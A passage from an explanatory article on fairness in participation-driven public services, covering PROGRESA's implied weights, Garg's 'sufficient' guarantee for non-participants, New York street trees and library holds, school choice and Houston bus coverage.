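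Björkegren and colleagues found a similar pattern in PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor families and encouraged them to send their children to school. The programme gave indigenous households higher priority, but these households also benefited more from it. When the researchers accounted for this larger benefit, they found that the programme had implicitly given indigenous households a lower weight than others.

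A city could calculate the weights implied by a draft policy and ask residents in a survey what weights they would use. People could then debate the specific gap between the two before the policy took effect. In Houston, for example, planners could have reported how many extra trips downtown they counted as equal to one trip that a north-eastern resident could no longer make.

The implied weights aren't necessarily what officials believed. Mexico's officials may not have known that indigenous households would benefit more, in which case the ranking reflects a factual mistake. The method also needs good estimates of how a programme affects different people. PROGRESA had a large randomised trial, but few local services do. The results also depend on which outcomes the researchers include. If they leave out safety, a policy that protects people from crime will appear to favour people in dangerous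 areas.

### A guarantee for people who don't take part

All of these systems rely on people taking part, and those who do are often better off. Garg proposes that a public body should use the preferences and information of people who participate, but provide a "sufficient" service to those who don't.

He applies it to New York's street trees, for which the city stopped taking residents' requests. The parks department could decide how many trees each neighbourhood gets according to need, then let requests influence where they go within it. Suppose the city has 100 trees for two neighbourhoods:

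| | Richer neighbourhood | Hotter neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 80 | 20 |
| Trees if the city follows requests | 80 | 20 |
| Trees if the city follows need | 30 | 70 |
| Trees planted where someone asked | 30 | 20 |
| Trees planted where staff chose | 0 | 50 |

Under Garg's compromise, 50 people in the richer neighbourhood ask for a tree and don't get one. He accepts that a guarantee can leave the most active users worse off, and wants policymakers and the public to decide openly how much of that loss is acceptable. He objects to a system that rewards participation only because nobody considered the alternative.

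Correcting for unequal use sometimes involves only a small trade-off. Patrons of the New York Public Library can have a book sent to their local branch from any other. Garg and colleagues found that people in richer areas used this service more, which drew books away from branches in poorer areas. They designed a system that changes which branch supplies each book. It can still fill every request without disproportionately emptying the shelves in areas where people make few requests.

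Other organisations reduce the effort of taking part. Feeding America, which distributes food to food banks across the United States, lets them bid for deliveries with a form of credit. Large food banks have staff to do this, but a small one can have a Feeding America employee bid for it, though it still has to describe its needs in broad terms.

The standard is harder to apply when a city's rules turn preferences directly into results. In New York, families rank their choices from more than 800 high school programmes, and an algorithm uses the rankings to assign places. A family that doesn't have time to research the programmes may miss a good school. Garg suggests giving everyone a sensible default or recommendation, but families have to notice and use the advice. In a vote on a public budget, giving extra weight to groups with low turnout may conflict with the principle of one person,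 one vote.

It is also unclear what "sufficient" means when there is far too little of something. New York's 100 housing vouchers can't provide even a minimum to every family at risk of homelessness, so guaranteeing a minimum doesn't determine who should get a voucher. The standard works better for services a city can provide everywhere at a basic level, such as buses, street repairs and trees.

Even then, the wording of the guarantee matters. Houston reserved about 20% of its planned bus budget for coverage, which protected an amount of spending but didn't promise any particular resident a usable service. A city could instead promise a bus at least every 30 minutes within half a mile of every home, if it could afford to. Residents and the city could both check that promise against a map and a timetable, without counting boardings or waiting for complaints.
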